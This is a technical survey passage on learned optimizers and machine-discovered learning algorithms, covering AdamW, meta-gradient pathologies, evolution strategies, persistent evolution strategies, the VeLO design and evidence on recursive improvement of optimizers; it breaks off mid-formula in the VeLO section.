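# Learned optimizers and machine-discovered learning algorithms: the record of attempts to improve the improver

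## What it means to learn a learning algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in thousands or millions of small steps until the network does its task well. The optimizer is the rule that turns information about the network's errors into changes to the weights, and it is the central part of a learning algorithm. People wrote almost all the optimizers now in use, including the best known, Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014.

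Researchers can also use a machine to produce an optimizer. They can train a small neural network to do the optimizer's work (a learned optimizer), or have a computer try out thousands of short programs and keep those that train networks best. Such work began around 1990 but reached a large scale only after about 2020. Hand-designed optimizers are still the dominant choice in practice, according to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026).

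### Gradient descent and AdamW

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. Write $\theta$ for the list of all the weights and $f(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that one weight rises slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

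$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the learning rate. For a "network" with one weight $\theta$ and the loss $f(\theta)=\theta^2$, the gradient is $2\theta$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step multiplies the weight by 0.8, so the weight shrinks steadily towards its best value, zero. With $\alpha = 1.1$, each step multiplies it by −1.2, so it changes sign and moves further from zero every time. *Gradient descent revisited via an adaptive online learning rate* (2018) describes the same failure in general, with the loss jumping about and eventually diverging when the rate is too high.

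Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples each time. Write $g_t$ for the gradient on the batch at step $t$. It is cheap but noisy, and momentum is the usual remedy. The optimizer keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sum:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha m_t$$

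With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient that stays the same from step to step builds up to ten times its size, while one that flips sign at every step shrinks to about half. The weights therefore move faster in directions where the gradient is consistent from batch to batch.

AdamW, the version of Adam that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced, is the hand-designed optimizer that later comparisons use most. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, both starting from zero:

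$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda \theta_t \right)$$

The middle line corrects for the start from zero, which would otherwise make the early averages too small. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ removes the scale of the gradient. At the first step a weight with a gradient of 10 and a weight with a gradient of 0.00001 both move by almost exactly $\alpha$, before decay. The user has five numbers to set:

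- $\alpha$, the learning rate, is roughly the distance a weight can travel in one step. The default is 0.001, and users normally change it over the run according to a schedule.
- $\beta_1$ (0.9) fixes how far back the average of the gradients reaches, about ten steps.
- $\beta_2$ (0.999) does the same for the squares, with a reach of about a thousand steps.
- $\epsilon$ ($10^{-8}$) prevents division by zero.
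- $\lambda$, the weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero and so discourages extreme values. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common setting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for large language models.

The position of $\lambda$ is what separates AdamW from Adam. Users of Adam used to add a penalty on large weights to the loss itself. The penalty then passed through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, and weights with large gradients shrank less than the others. AdamW applies the decay outside the division, so all weights shrink at the same rate. (The formula above follows the PyTorch software library, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter's original kept the two apart so that users could tune them separately.)

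Kingma and Ba chose much of this design. They could have kept one average or three, or used something other than a square root. A search might find a better option for any of these choices.

### Two nested loops

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the whole formula with a small neural network. In slightly simplified notation, their update is

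$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_\phi(g_t, h_t)$$

where $u_\phi$ is the small network, $\phi$ its own weights, and $h_t$ whatever it has stored from earlier steps. There are now two sets of weights and two training processes, one inside the other. The inner loop is an ordinary training problem, the inner task, in which $u_\phi$ changes $\theta$. The outer loop, meta-training, changes $\phi$. One round of meta-training goes like this:

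1. Draw an inner task: a dataset, a network to train on it, and random starting values for $\theta$.
2. Train that network with the current $u_\phi$ for some number of steps. This stretch of training is an unroll.
3. Score the result.
4. Change $\phi$ so that the score improves, and start again with another task.

The score is the meta-loss. For an unroll of $T$ steps and a collection $\mathcal D$ of inner tasks $\tau$, it is an average over tasks:

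$$\mathcal L(\phi) = \mathbb E_{\tau \sim \mathcal D}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f_\tau(\theta_t) \right]$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the expected value over tasks drawn at random from $\mathcal D$, and the weights $w_t$ set how much each step counts. If only $w_T$ is nonzero, the meta-loss is the final loss, which is usually what a user cares about. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead set every $w_t$ to 1, because the final loss alone gives the outer loop very little information about earlier steps. The loss can also come from data that the inner loop does not train on. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) used such data, so that meta-training favoured optimizers whose networks perform well on new examples.

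Changing $\phi$ in the right direction requires the meta-gradient, the gradient of $\mathcal L$ with respect to $\phi$. Estimating it takes a lot of compute because each estimate requires at least one unroll, which is a segment of a training run. Researchers reduce the compute by using small inner tasks and short unrolls, but both have drawbacks. Metz and colleagues point out that a meta-loss over short unrolls can have its minimum at a different $\phi$ from the meta-loss over full runs, so meta-training may tune the optimizer for the wrong objective.

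In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) meta-trained a network of 37,389 weights on four inner networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each. Their meta-loss sums the relative change in held-out loss over the unroll. Meta-training took 64 updates of $\phi$ and 0.87 hours on one GPU. They then used the learned optimizer, unchanged, to train a small BERT language model for 100,000 steps, and it reached a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. On a small GPT, the learned optimizer reached 4.250 and Adam 4.268.

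Those numbers need some care, partly because Adam ran with default settings on every task. Choi and colleagues chose this on purpose, to compare optimizers as they come out of the box, but tuning Adam's settings for each task might well have closed the small gap on the GPT. In both language models, Adam also trained the first and last layers in the "learned" runs. When the learned optimizer trains all the weights of the GPT, each step takes 2.3 times as long as with Adam, so an optimizer that makes more progress per step can still make less per hour.

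The BERT run does show transfer to a task far from anything in meta-training. This is called meta-generalization, meaning how well a learned algorithm works on tasks, model sizes and run lengths absent from its meta-training. It differs from ordinary generalization in that the examples are whole training problems rather than, say, pictures. *Celo2* (2026) reports a learned optimizer that trained an image model in runs 25 times longer than any in its meta-training, on a task 30,000 times larger.

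The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which Andrychowicz and colleagues cite, give a theoretical reason not to expect such transfer by default. The theorems concern optimization over finite sets of possibilities and show that no method beats random search when averaged over all conceivable problems. An optimizer can therefore gain only by specializing in some class of problems. For a learned optimizer, the collection $\mathcal D$ sets that class. If $\mathcal D$ contains only small image classifiers, the meta-loss does not reward good performance on a large language model.

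### What the searches have looked for

One way to learn a learning algorithm is to search over the weights $\phi$ of a network that acts as the optimizer. Because $\phi$ is a list of real numbers, meta-training can adjust it gradually. VeLO, which a Google team published in 2022, is the largest attempt of this kind.

Other projects search for code. AutoML-Zero (2020) assembled whole learning algorithms from elementary mathematical operations. Programs don't change gradually, since altering one line can ruin them. A program search therefore alters candidates at random or by some heuristic, runs them on proxy tasks that need little compute, and keeps the best. But people can read the resulting program, and running it often takes little compute.

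The last thing that can be learned is the update rule of a reinforcement-learning agent. Such an agent, for example a program that plays video games, learns from rewards for its actions and is never given the right answer. Its learning algorithm has to turn sparse, delayed rewards into training targets for the network, which leaves a designer more freedom than choosing an optimizer does. The systems LPG (2020) and DiscoRL (2025) learned such rules from the experience of many agents.

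### Origins

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, namely solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. He also wanted the system to improve its strategies for improving strategies, and so on. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) recalls that the thesis applied genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs by mutation and selection, to genetic programming itself. He conceded in the 1987 abstract that the results contained no concrete case of self-reference and that the machines of the day were far too weak to make one likely.

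The other early line was more modest and closer to present practice. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, working in Montréal, looked for a biologically plausible rule by which connections between neurons might change in *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (1991, first issued as a university report in 1990). They wrote the rule as a function with a few adjustable parameters, gave it only information available at the connection, and used the same function in many neurons. Gradient descent or a genetic algorithm then set the parameters, so this was already the two-loop scheme. The same three researchers searched over programs in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994). In *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (1995), they fitted rules on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which is a test of meta-generalization.

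The researchers who revived learned optimizers in the 2010s based their confidence on an analogy with computer vision. Engineers once designed by hand the features, such as edges and textures, that a program should look for in an image. Deep networks learned their own features from data and did much better. Andrychowicz and colleagues, and later Metz and colleagues, argued that learned optimizers would likewise replace hand-designed ones.

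The analogy is reasonable, but an optimizer is harder to learn than image features. A network that learns features gets a training signal from each image in a fraction of a second, whereas a learned optimizer has to train another model for a series of steps, called an unroll, to get one. Metz and colleagues assembled an unusually large collection of about 6,000 tasks in 2020, but a standard image dataset holds over a million pictures. They also had to keep each training step under 100 milliseconds, which ruled out the large models that people most wanted to train. And learned optimizers have to compete with hand-designed ones that rest on decades of research.

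### A question in two parts

An optimizer improves networks, so a search for better optimizers is an attempt to improve an improver. Can such a search find a better optimizer than the ones people already have, and would that optimizer then speed up the search for the next one?

A direct comparison can settle the first part. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of self-improving systems, put it in symbols. Let $P(L_0)$ be the learner that a learning procedure $P$ produces from a starting learner $L_0$ with a fixed budget, and let $J$ measure how well that learner performs. The new procedure $P'$ is better if

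$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0))$$

A yes to the first part of the question does not imply a yes to the second. Luo and colleagues group learned optimizers, AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL together because in all of them the search changes the learning procedure, while the search itself stays as its designers built it.

The loop could close most directly for learned optimizers, because an optimizer has to train their weights $\phi$. This is usually AdamW or a similar rule, but Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tried using learned optimizers instead in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. For this to help, the learned optimizer must be good at meta-training, where gradients are noisy and take a lot of compute, as well as at the inner tasks. The programs in a code search have no weights to train, so a better optimizer could help there only indirectly, for instance by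 reducing the compute needed to train a language model that proposes the next programs.

One successful round would not show whether later rounds would bring similar gains. Suppose the first new optimizer makes the search 1.5 times as fast, the next multiplies its speed by 1.25, the next by 1.125, and so on, with each gain half the last. The search would keep getting faster but never reach 2.4 times its original speed. Arguments about an intelligence explosion depend on gains that do not shrink this quickly.

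### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites parts of its own code, including its learning algorithm, only after proving from axioms that the rewrite is useful. Nobody is close to such a proof for the optimizers discussed here. Mathematicians can prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum of certain functions, mainly convex ones, which have a single valley, but the loss of a modern network is not convex. The practical advantage of an optimizer, reaching a given loss in fewer steps or hours, also depends on the data and the network, and no axioms describe those well enough for a proof.

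The same is true of hand-designed optimizers. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that applying weight decay outside the division is different from adding the usual penalty to the loss, whatever multiple of the sum of the squared weights the user picks as the penalty. They learned that it is better from experiments on image classification, where test error fell by 15% in relative terms. A machine search also keeps a candidate because it scored better, but the search works faster.

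Scores are noisy, so the highest score in a search over many candidates is partly luck. If 100 candidates are equally good and their scores vary at random around the true value, the best score will be on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Scoring the winner again on tasks not used in the selection corrects for this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% rescored the winner in this way.

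Tests of the second part of the question are rarer still. A proper test gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting point and budget, then compares what they produce. Chen and colleagues found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure had made this comparison, which is expensive because each data point requires a whole search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system spent eight days proposing 99 rewrites of an AI research agent's code and kept the seven that raised the agent's score on hidden evaluations, from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers also put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting. It found improvements too, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it did the job better than the agent that people had built.

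## The first neural-network optimizers and why they were hard to train

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, to do the optimizer's work. Even a small inner network has thousands of weights, and an LSTM that took in all their gradients at once would have been far too large, so they gave each weight its own copy of one small LSTM. The copies shared parameters $\phi$, but each received only the gradient of its own weight and kept its own memory. Each copy had two layers of 20 units and stored 80 numbers for its weight, whereas Adam stores two.

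They trained $\phi$ by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through a computation to find how its result depends on each parameter. On the simpler tasks an inner run lasted 100 steps, and they backpropagated through 20 of them at a time. To avoid computing second derivatives, they treated the inner gradients as fixed, even though a different $\phi$ would have changed the inner weights and therefore the later gradients.

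The four kinds of inner task were random quadratic functions of ten variables, a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with one hidden layer of 20 units, a convolutional network for small photographs (CIFAR-10), and "neural art", in which the optimizer adjusts the pixels of a picture until it takes on the style of a painting. The LSTM reduced the loss faster than SGD, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov momentum on all of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues had tuned the other optimizers' learning rates for each problem but left their remaining settings at the defaults.

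The LSTM's advantage partly carried over to new conditions. On the digit classifier it was still ahead after 200 steps, twice the length of its meta-training runs, and it also did well when the classifier had 40 hidden units or a second layer. It failed when the researchers replaced the classifier's sigmoid units, which squeeze their input into the range from 0 to 1, with ReLUs, which set negative inputs to zero and were used in almost all image networks at the time.

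### Toy problems and ImageNet

*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) reported a second weakness in the 2016 design, which stopped making progress in long runs, even on problems from its own meta-training. The replacement used recurrent networks at three levels so that information could pass between weights: one of only 10 units for each weight, a larger one for each layer, and one for the whole inner network. It also included features of hand-designed optimizers, such as running averages of the gradient over several timescales and Adam's division by the gradient's typical size.

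The meta-training tasks were small mathematical problems, none of which involved neural networks. The researchers chose problems such as narrow curved valleys, quadratic bowls and functions with added noise to represent difficulties that occur in real training. They also varied run lengths at random, including some very long runs, to discourage the optimizer from specializing in short ones.

This optimizer matched Adam on small image networks. On two large networks, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, it performed about as well as hand-designed optimizers tuned for those networks during the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps of training on the ImageNet photo collection. Training then stalled, and the loss on Inception V3 settled at about 6.5. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9, so most of the earlier improvement had been lost. With small batches, the optimizer was also much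 slower than Adam in elapsed time.

More varied tasks had evidently helped with new networks, but long runs remained a problem because of the meta-gradient, as even a one-weight example shows.

### Exploding and vanishing meta-gradients

Take the simplest possible optimizer, gradient descent, and let meta-training adjust only its learning rate $\alpha$. The inner task is to minimize $f(x) = \tfrac12 h x^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hx$, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1-\alpha h$. After $T$ steps from $x_0$, the loss and its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ are

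$$f(x_T) = \tfrac12 h (1-\alpha h)^{2T} x_0^2, \qquad \frac{d f(x_T)}{d\alpha} = -T h^2 (1-\alpha h)^{2T-1} x_0^2$$

The derivative is the meta-gradient. With $h = x_0 = 1$ it takes these values:

| Learning rate $\alpha$ | Meta-gradient, $T=10$ | Meta-gradient, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.2 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2.1 | 61 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

With 100 steps, moving $\alpha$ from 1.9 to 2.1 multiplies the meta-gradient by about 10¹⁷, so no single outer-loop step size suits both values. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the meta-gradient is too small for the 32-bit numbers commonly used in training, so it rounds to zero.

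On this task the vanishing does no harm, because at $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is almost zero as well. A real network is harder because its loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the curvature changes during training. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, give the general formula for gradient descent. In the notation used here it is

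$$\frac{d f(\theta_T)}{d\alpha} = -\,g_T^{\top} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \left( \prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \alpha H_j) \right) g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at step $i$ and $H_j$ is the Hessian at step $j$, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction. Each matrix $I - \alpha H_j$ does the work of the factor $1-\alpha h$. If these matrices repeatedly stretch some direction, the product can grow exponentially with the length of the unroll. (The shortcut of 2016 removes the Hessians and with them the product, but the result is then no longer the true meta-gradient.)

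Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, connected this to chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they change the outcome, as happens in the weather. Any process that applies the same rule repeatedly has a derivative of this form, with one matrix per step. Each matrix, called a Jacobian, describes how a small change in the state before the step alters the state after it. Small changes grow when the Jacobians tend to have eigenvalues larger than 1 in magnitude. The researchers found exploding gradients in simulations of walking robots and of packed disks, as well as in learned optimizers.

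Chaos needs a loss with more structure than the quadratic, on which $x$ either shrinks or grows in a regular way. In the 2019 paper, Metz and colleagues used $f(w) = (w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has one valley at $w = 0$ and a deeper one near 3.5, and ran gradient descent with momentum from $w = -1.2$. With little momentum, $w$ stops in the first valley. With more, it rolls through into the second, and with more still, it swings between the two before settling. The final loss jumps at certain values of the momentum. Its derivative is enormous at a jump and, between jumps, contains no information about where the better valley is.

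They saw something similar in a small neural network trained with Adam for 40 steps. With all randomness fixed, they tried 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%. The runs began almost identically and ended with very different weights. These learning rates are more than a hundred times Adam's default, so ordinary training may well be less sensitive to such small changes, but an optimizer at the start of meta-training can easily take steps that are too large.

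### What short unrolls leave out

The obvious remedy is to keep $T$ small. In the table above, the meta-gradient at $\alpha = 2.1$ is a manageable 61 after ten steps. Researchers can cut a long inner run into short segments and backpropagate through one segment at a time, a method called truncation. Truncation also saves memory, because backpropagation must store every intermediate state in the segment it covers, and it lets researchers update $\phi$ after each segment.

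But truncation treats the weights at the start of each segment as constants that don't depend on $\phi$. If an update that $\phi$ produces at step 50 lowers the loss at step 5,000, the meta-gradient omits that effect because no segment contains both steps. The estimate is therefore biased, and averaging over more samples doesn't remove the error.

Metz and colleagues tested how segment length affects meta-training by tuning only Adam's learning rate. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST for 10,000 steps per run, started the learning rate at 0.001, which was already close to the best value, and let meta-training adjust it. With short segments, the learning rate fell and the meta-loss got worse. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the rate rose and the meta-loss improved. The sum of the truncated meta-gradients tended to point in the opposite direction from the true meta-gradient,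 so more meta-training on short segments would have made the optimizer worse.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, attributed the bias of short segments towards small steps to noise combined with uneven curvature. Suppose a loss has a steep direction with curvature 1 and a shallow one with curvature 0.01, and each batch of data shifts the apparent minimum at random. With a learning rate of 1, the noise keeps the weight bouncing in the steep direction. Cutting the rate to 0.1 removes about nine-tenths of the loss from this bouncing within 15 steps. In the shallow direction, however, 100 steps at the new rate reduce the distance to the minimum by only 10%, compared with 63% at the old rate. A meta-loss that covers 15 steps includes the benefit of less bouncing but almost none of the effect of slower progress in the shallow direction.

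Wu and colleagues worked this out exactly for a quadratic with 1,000 directions and runs of 250 steps. They compared a schedule that minimizes the final loss with a greedy one that picks the best learning rate and momentum for the next step only:

| Schedule | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Optimized for the final loss | 4.25 |
| Best fixed learning rate and momentum | 42.19 |
| Greedy | 63.86 |

Looking one step ahead was thus worse than not adapting at all. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. For plain SGD, it is also provably optimal if the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction. Training a neural network on small batches normally meets neither condition.

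A somewhat longer horizon did not solve the problem. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues fitted one learning-rate schedule to a horizon of 100 steps, which was typical of research at the time, and another to 20,000 steps, then ran both for 20,000. The short-horizon schedule ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher, although the gap in classification errors was smaller. Their experiments adjusted only learning rates and momentum, but a learned optimizer can acquire the same fault if its network learns to reduce the step size over time.

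### Evolution strategies

Long unrolls give meta-gradients that explode and short ones give meta-gradients that are wrong. Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the first problem by doing without backpropagation through the inner run. One estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw a random change $\epsilon$ to the optimizer's parameters, with each entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
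2. Train the inner network once with $\phi + \epsilon$ and once with $\phi - \epsilon$, from the same starting weights and on the same data.
3. Subtract the second meta-loss from the first and multiply $\epsilon$ by the difference.
4. Repeat with other random changes and average.

For $n$ pairs of runs the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2 n \sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \left[ \mathcal L(\phi + \epsilon_i) - \mathcal L(\phi - \epsilon_i) \right]$$

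If $\phi + \epsilon$ gives a lower loss than $\phi - \epsilon$, the difference is negative, and an outer loop that moves against $\hat g$ will move towards $\epsilon$. The average over many pairs is the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss,

$$\mathcal L_\sigma(\phi) = \mathbb E_{\epsilon}\left[ \mathcal L(\phi + \epsilon) \right]$$

which replaces the value at each point by an average over its neighbourhood. Smoothing turns cliffs into slopes. If the meta-loss always lies between 0 and $B$, the smoothed version can nowhere be steeper than about $0.4B/\sigma$, however long the unroll. Meta-training can then pass over small bumps and sense a better region some distance away. In exchange, $\phi$ ends up at the minimum of the smoothed meta-loss, which may lie away from the minimum of the original, and a larger $\sigma$ makes this discrepancy worse.

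Researchers could also estimate the gradient of the smoothed meta-loss by backpropagation, averaging the exact derivatives at many nearby points. Metz and colleagues show that this can be far less precise than ES, even though it uses more information. Their example is a gentle bowl with a ripple of height 0.1 on top. As the ripple gets finer, its slopes get steeper and the exact derivatives vary more from point to point. The ripple's height stays the same, so the loss values that ES uses vary no more than before. In their tests on learned optimizers, the smoothed meta-loss looked well behaved even where the variance of the exact meta-gradient exploded. However, they chose the clearest of ten examples, and many random directions showed no such problem.

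ES is robust, but its gradient estimates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of parameters. Each pair of runs tests one random direction, and in a space of $P$ dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. When the meta-loss is nearly linear around $\phi$, the variance of an estimate from one pair is about $P+1$ times the squared length of the true gradient. An optimizer with 1,000 parameters therefore needs about 1,000 pairs of inner runs before the signal is as large as the noise. The pairs can run on separate machines, and VeLO was later trained with ES at a large scale.

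In 2019 Metz and colleagues combined the two estimators, backpropagation and ES, weighting each by the inverse of its measured variance. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about 100,000 times smaller than that of the ES estimate. Later it was about 10²⁰ times larger, so the weighting shifted to ES. The team also gradually lengthened the unrolls from 50 steps to 10,000.

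Their optimizer was a plain network with one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 parameters, which they applied to each weight separately. They taught it to train one type of small convolutional network, with 20,000 weights, on sets of ten image classes. They compared it with Adam, tuning eight settings, including learning-rate decay and regularization, in about 100,000 training runs. The learned optimizer had the lower average loss on most of 100 tasks with unseen image classes, and in their timed comparisons it took less time as well as fewer steps. As far as they knew, no earlier learned optimizer had been competitive in running time.

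This baseline was much stronger than the 2016 one, so the result is good evidence that learned optimizers can beat strong baselines on the kind of task they were trained for. It is weaker evidence for general use, because the main test kept the architecture fixed. The optimizer also worked on a deeper network for MNIST, but Metz and colleagues did not aim for broad transfer. Meta-training also remained delicate. Results varied with the starting values of $\phi$, fixed unrolls of 10 or 100 steps converged poorly, and each estimator alone did worse than the two combined.

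### Persistent evolution strategies

ES over a full run of 10,000 steps allows only one update of $\phi$ per run. Cutting the run into segments allows many more but brings back the truncation bias, because the random changes affect only the segment in which they occur. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to keep the short segments and remove this bias. Their method, PES, works as follows:

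1. Start $N$ copies of the inner run, in pairs, and give each copy a running total $\xi$, which begins at zero.
2. Draw a new $\epsilon$ for each pair. Continue one copy for a few steps with $\phi + \epsilon$ and the other with $\phi - \epsilon$, each from the weights it had reached.
3. Add to each copy's $\xi$ the change it has just received.
4. Multiply each copy's loss on this segment by its $\xi$, average over the copies, divide by $\sigma^2$, and use the result to update $\phi$.
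5. Go back to the second step, keeping the inner weights and the totals until the run ends.

For segment $t$ the estimate is

$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_t^{(i)} L_t^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_t^{(i)} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \epsilon_\tau^{(i)}$$

Ordinary ES on segments has $\epsilon_t$ where PES has $\xi_t$, and it starts all copies of a segment from the same weights. To see what the running total does, write $\phi_\tau$ for the parameters as used in segment $\tau$. For small changes, the loss in segment $t$ is approximately

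$$L_t \approx L_t(\phi) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \epsilon_\tau^{\top} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \phi_\tau}$$

Changes from different segments are independent, so their products average to zero. Multiplying by $\epsilon_t$ therefore keeps only the last term of the sum, the effect of $\phi$ within the current segment, while multiplying by $\xi_t$ keeps every term, including the effect of early choices on late losses.

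Vicol and colleagues tested PES on the 2019 optimizer design, with 1,000-step inner runs on CIFAR-10 split into four-step segments. PES reached a lower meta-loss than ES on the same segments, and its results depended less on the starting values of $\phi$. On a toy problem where short unrolls give a meta-gradient with the wrong sign, truncated backpropagation failed with segments of 1 or 10 steps, while PES with 1,000 copies did almost as well as an exact method.

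The drawback is again variance, because the running total accumulates randomness and old changes add noise even if they no longer matter. In the analysis by Vicol and colleagues, splitting a run into 250 segments raises the variance to roughly 125 times that of a single full unroll if each segment's loss depends only on the change in that segment and the segments' gradients are unrelated. If the gradients agree, splitting reduces the variance. In a test on real text with a small recurrent network, the variance first fell as the number of segments increased, then rose in proportion to it.

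The proof that PES is unbiased also assumes that $\phi$ stays fixed throughout the run. In practice, the outer loop updates $\phi$ after every segment, so the inner weights and the totals partly reflect earlier values of $\phi$. Small outer steps keep this error low but slow meta-training.

### The case against gradient descent

*Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) draws a more radical conclusion from exploding gradients: "gradient descent is unfit to produce learning systems". Yom argues that learning takes many steps and that the derivative of a long process either explodes or vanishes, so gradient descent cannot find behaviour whose benefits come late. Random search can, but it takes too much computation in large models. Estimating a gradient by randomly changing $d$ parameters takes on the order of $d^2$ noisy measurements, or 10¹⁸ for a billion parameters.

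Yom's illustration is a rule that moves a point between −1 and 1 by stretching and folding the interval. With the settings in the example, each step multiplies a small difference between two points by at least 1.25, so 100 steps would multiply it by more than a billion if the interval had room. The point's long-run average position nevertheless depends smoothly on the settings. Backpropagating through more steps gives larger and more useless estimates of this dependence, while random changes to the settings give a good one.

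The example is correct, but it is a worst case because every step stretches differences between nearby weights. A working optimizer shrinks those differences in many directions, so backpropagation can still be informative. The 2019 ablations support this, since adding backpropagation to ES improved the learned optimizer even though inner runs lasted 10,000 steps. DiscoRL also used meta-gradients from backpropagation to learn a reinforcement-learning rule.

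The argument about compute depends on which parameters $d$ counts. For a learned optimizer, $d$ is the number of entries in $\phi$, about 1,000 in the 2019 design, however large the inner network is. Random search at that size takes a lot of compute but is feasible. Yom's dilemma applies in full only if a good learning algorithm needs millions or billions of parameters of its own. Large language models may be such a case, since they can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, but gradient descent produced that ability. Yom mentions this ability as one of the closest approaches so far to the way a child learns.

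Yom instead proposes a network that keeps making random changes to its own weights. An outer loop simulates several possible futures, continues from the most successful and tunes two timescales. Yom hopes that selection would favour networks whose random changes tend to be useful, which would reduce the number of directions to search. Yom supports the design with simulations of one or two variables but does not use it to train a neural network.

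## The VeLO optimizer and its independent test

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) at Google wanted VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", to work on a new network without the user choosing a learning rate or any other setting. They used about a hundred times as much compute as in their 2020 project and about a thousand times as many tasks.

### Two levels of network

A learned optimizer runs once for every weight at every step, so its network has to be very small. But Metz and colleagues found that optimizers made only of such small networks were strong on single tasks but lacked the capacity to handle many kinds of task. Their solution was to add a large network that runs once for each tensor, the array in which software stores weights. A layer usually has one or a few tensors, and a model with hundreds of millions of weights may have only a few hundred, so the large network adds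 little to the running time.

In VeLO, each tensor has an LSTM with 512 units, which receives a summary of how training is going. Each weight has a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the change to that weight. The LSTM determines the tiny network's own weights by mixing sets of weights from a bank produced by meta-training. Two tensors in the same model can thus follow different update rules, and the rule for one tensor can change during the run. The LSTM also sets a step size for its tensor. VeLO then scales each change by the tensor's norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights, so tensors with larger weights take larger steps.

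For each weight, VeLO stores running averages of the gradient over three timescales and one running average of its square. Adam stores one of each, so VeLO needs about twice as much memory. Each tensor's LSTM receives statistics of that tensor's averages, along with two kinds of information that Adam does not use.

One of VeLO's inputs is the training loss. VeLO compares averages of the loss over ten timescales and turns them into numbers near −1 when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when it is rising. To see whether VeLO uses these numbers, Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier and gave VeLO the validation loss, measured on held-out data, instead of the training loss. Once the classifier began to overfit, VeLO took smaller steps and the overfitting slowed, although meta-training had not used validation loss.

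The other is progress through the run. The user declares the total number of steps $T$ in advance, and at step $t$ the LSTM receives nine numbers of the form

$$\tanh\left(10\left(\frac{t}{T} - s\right)\right)$$

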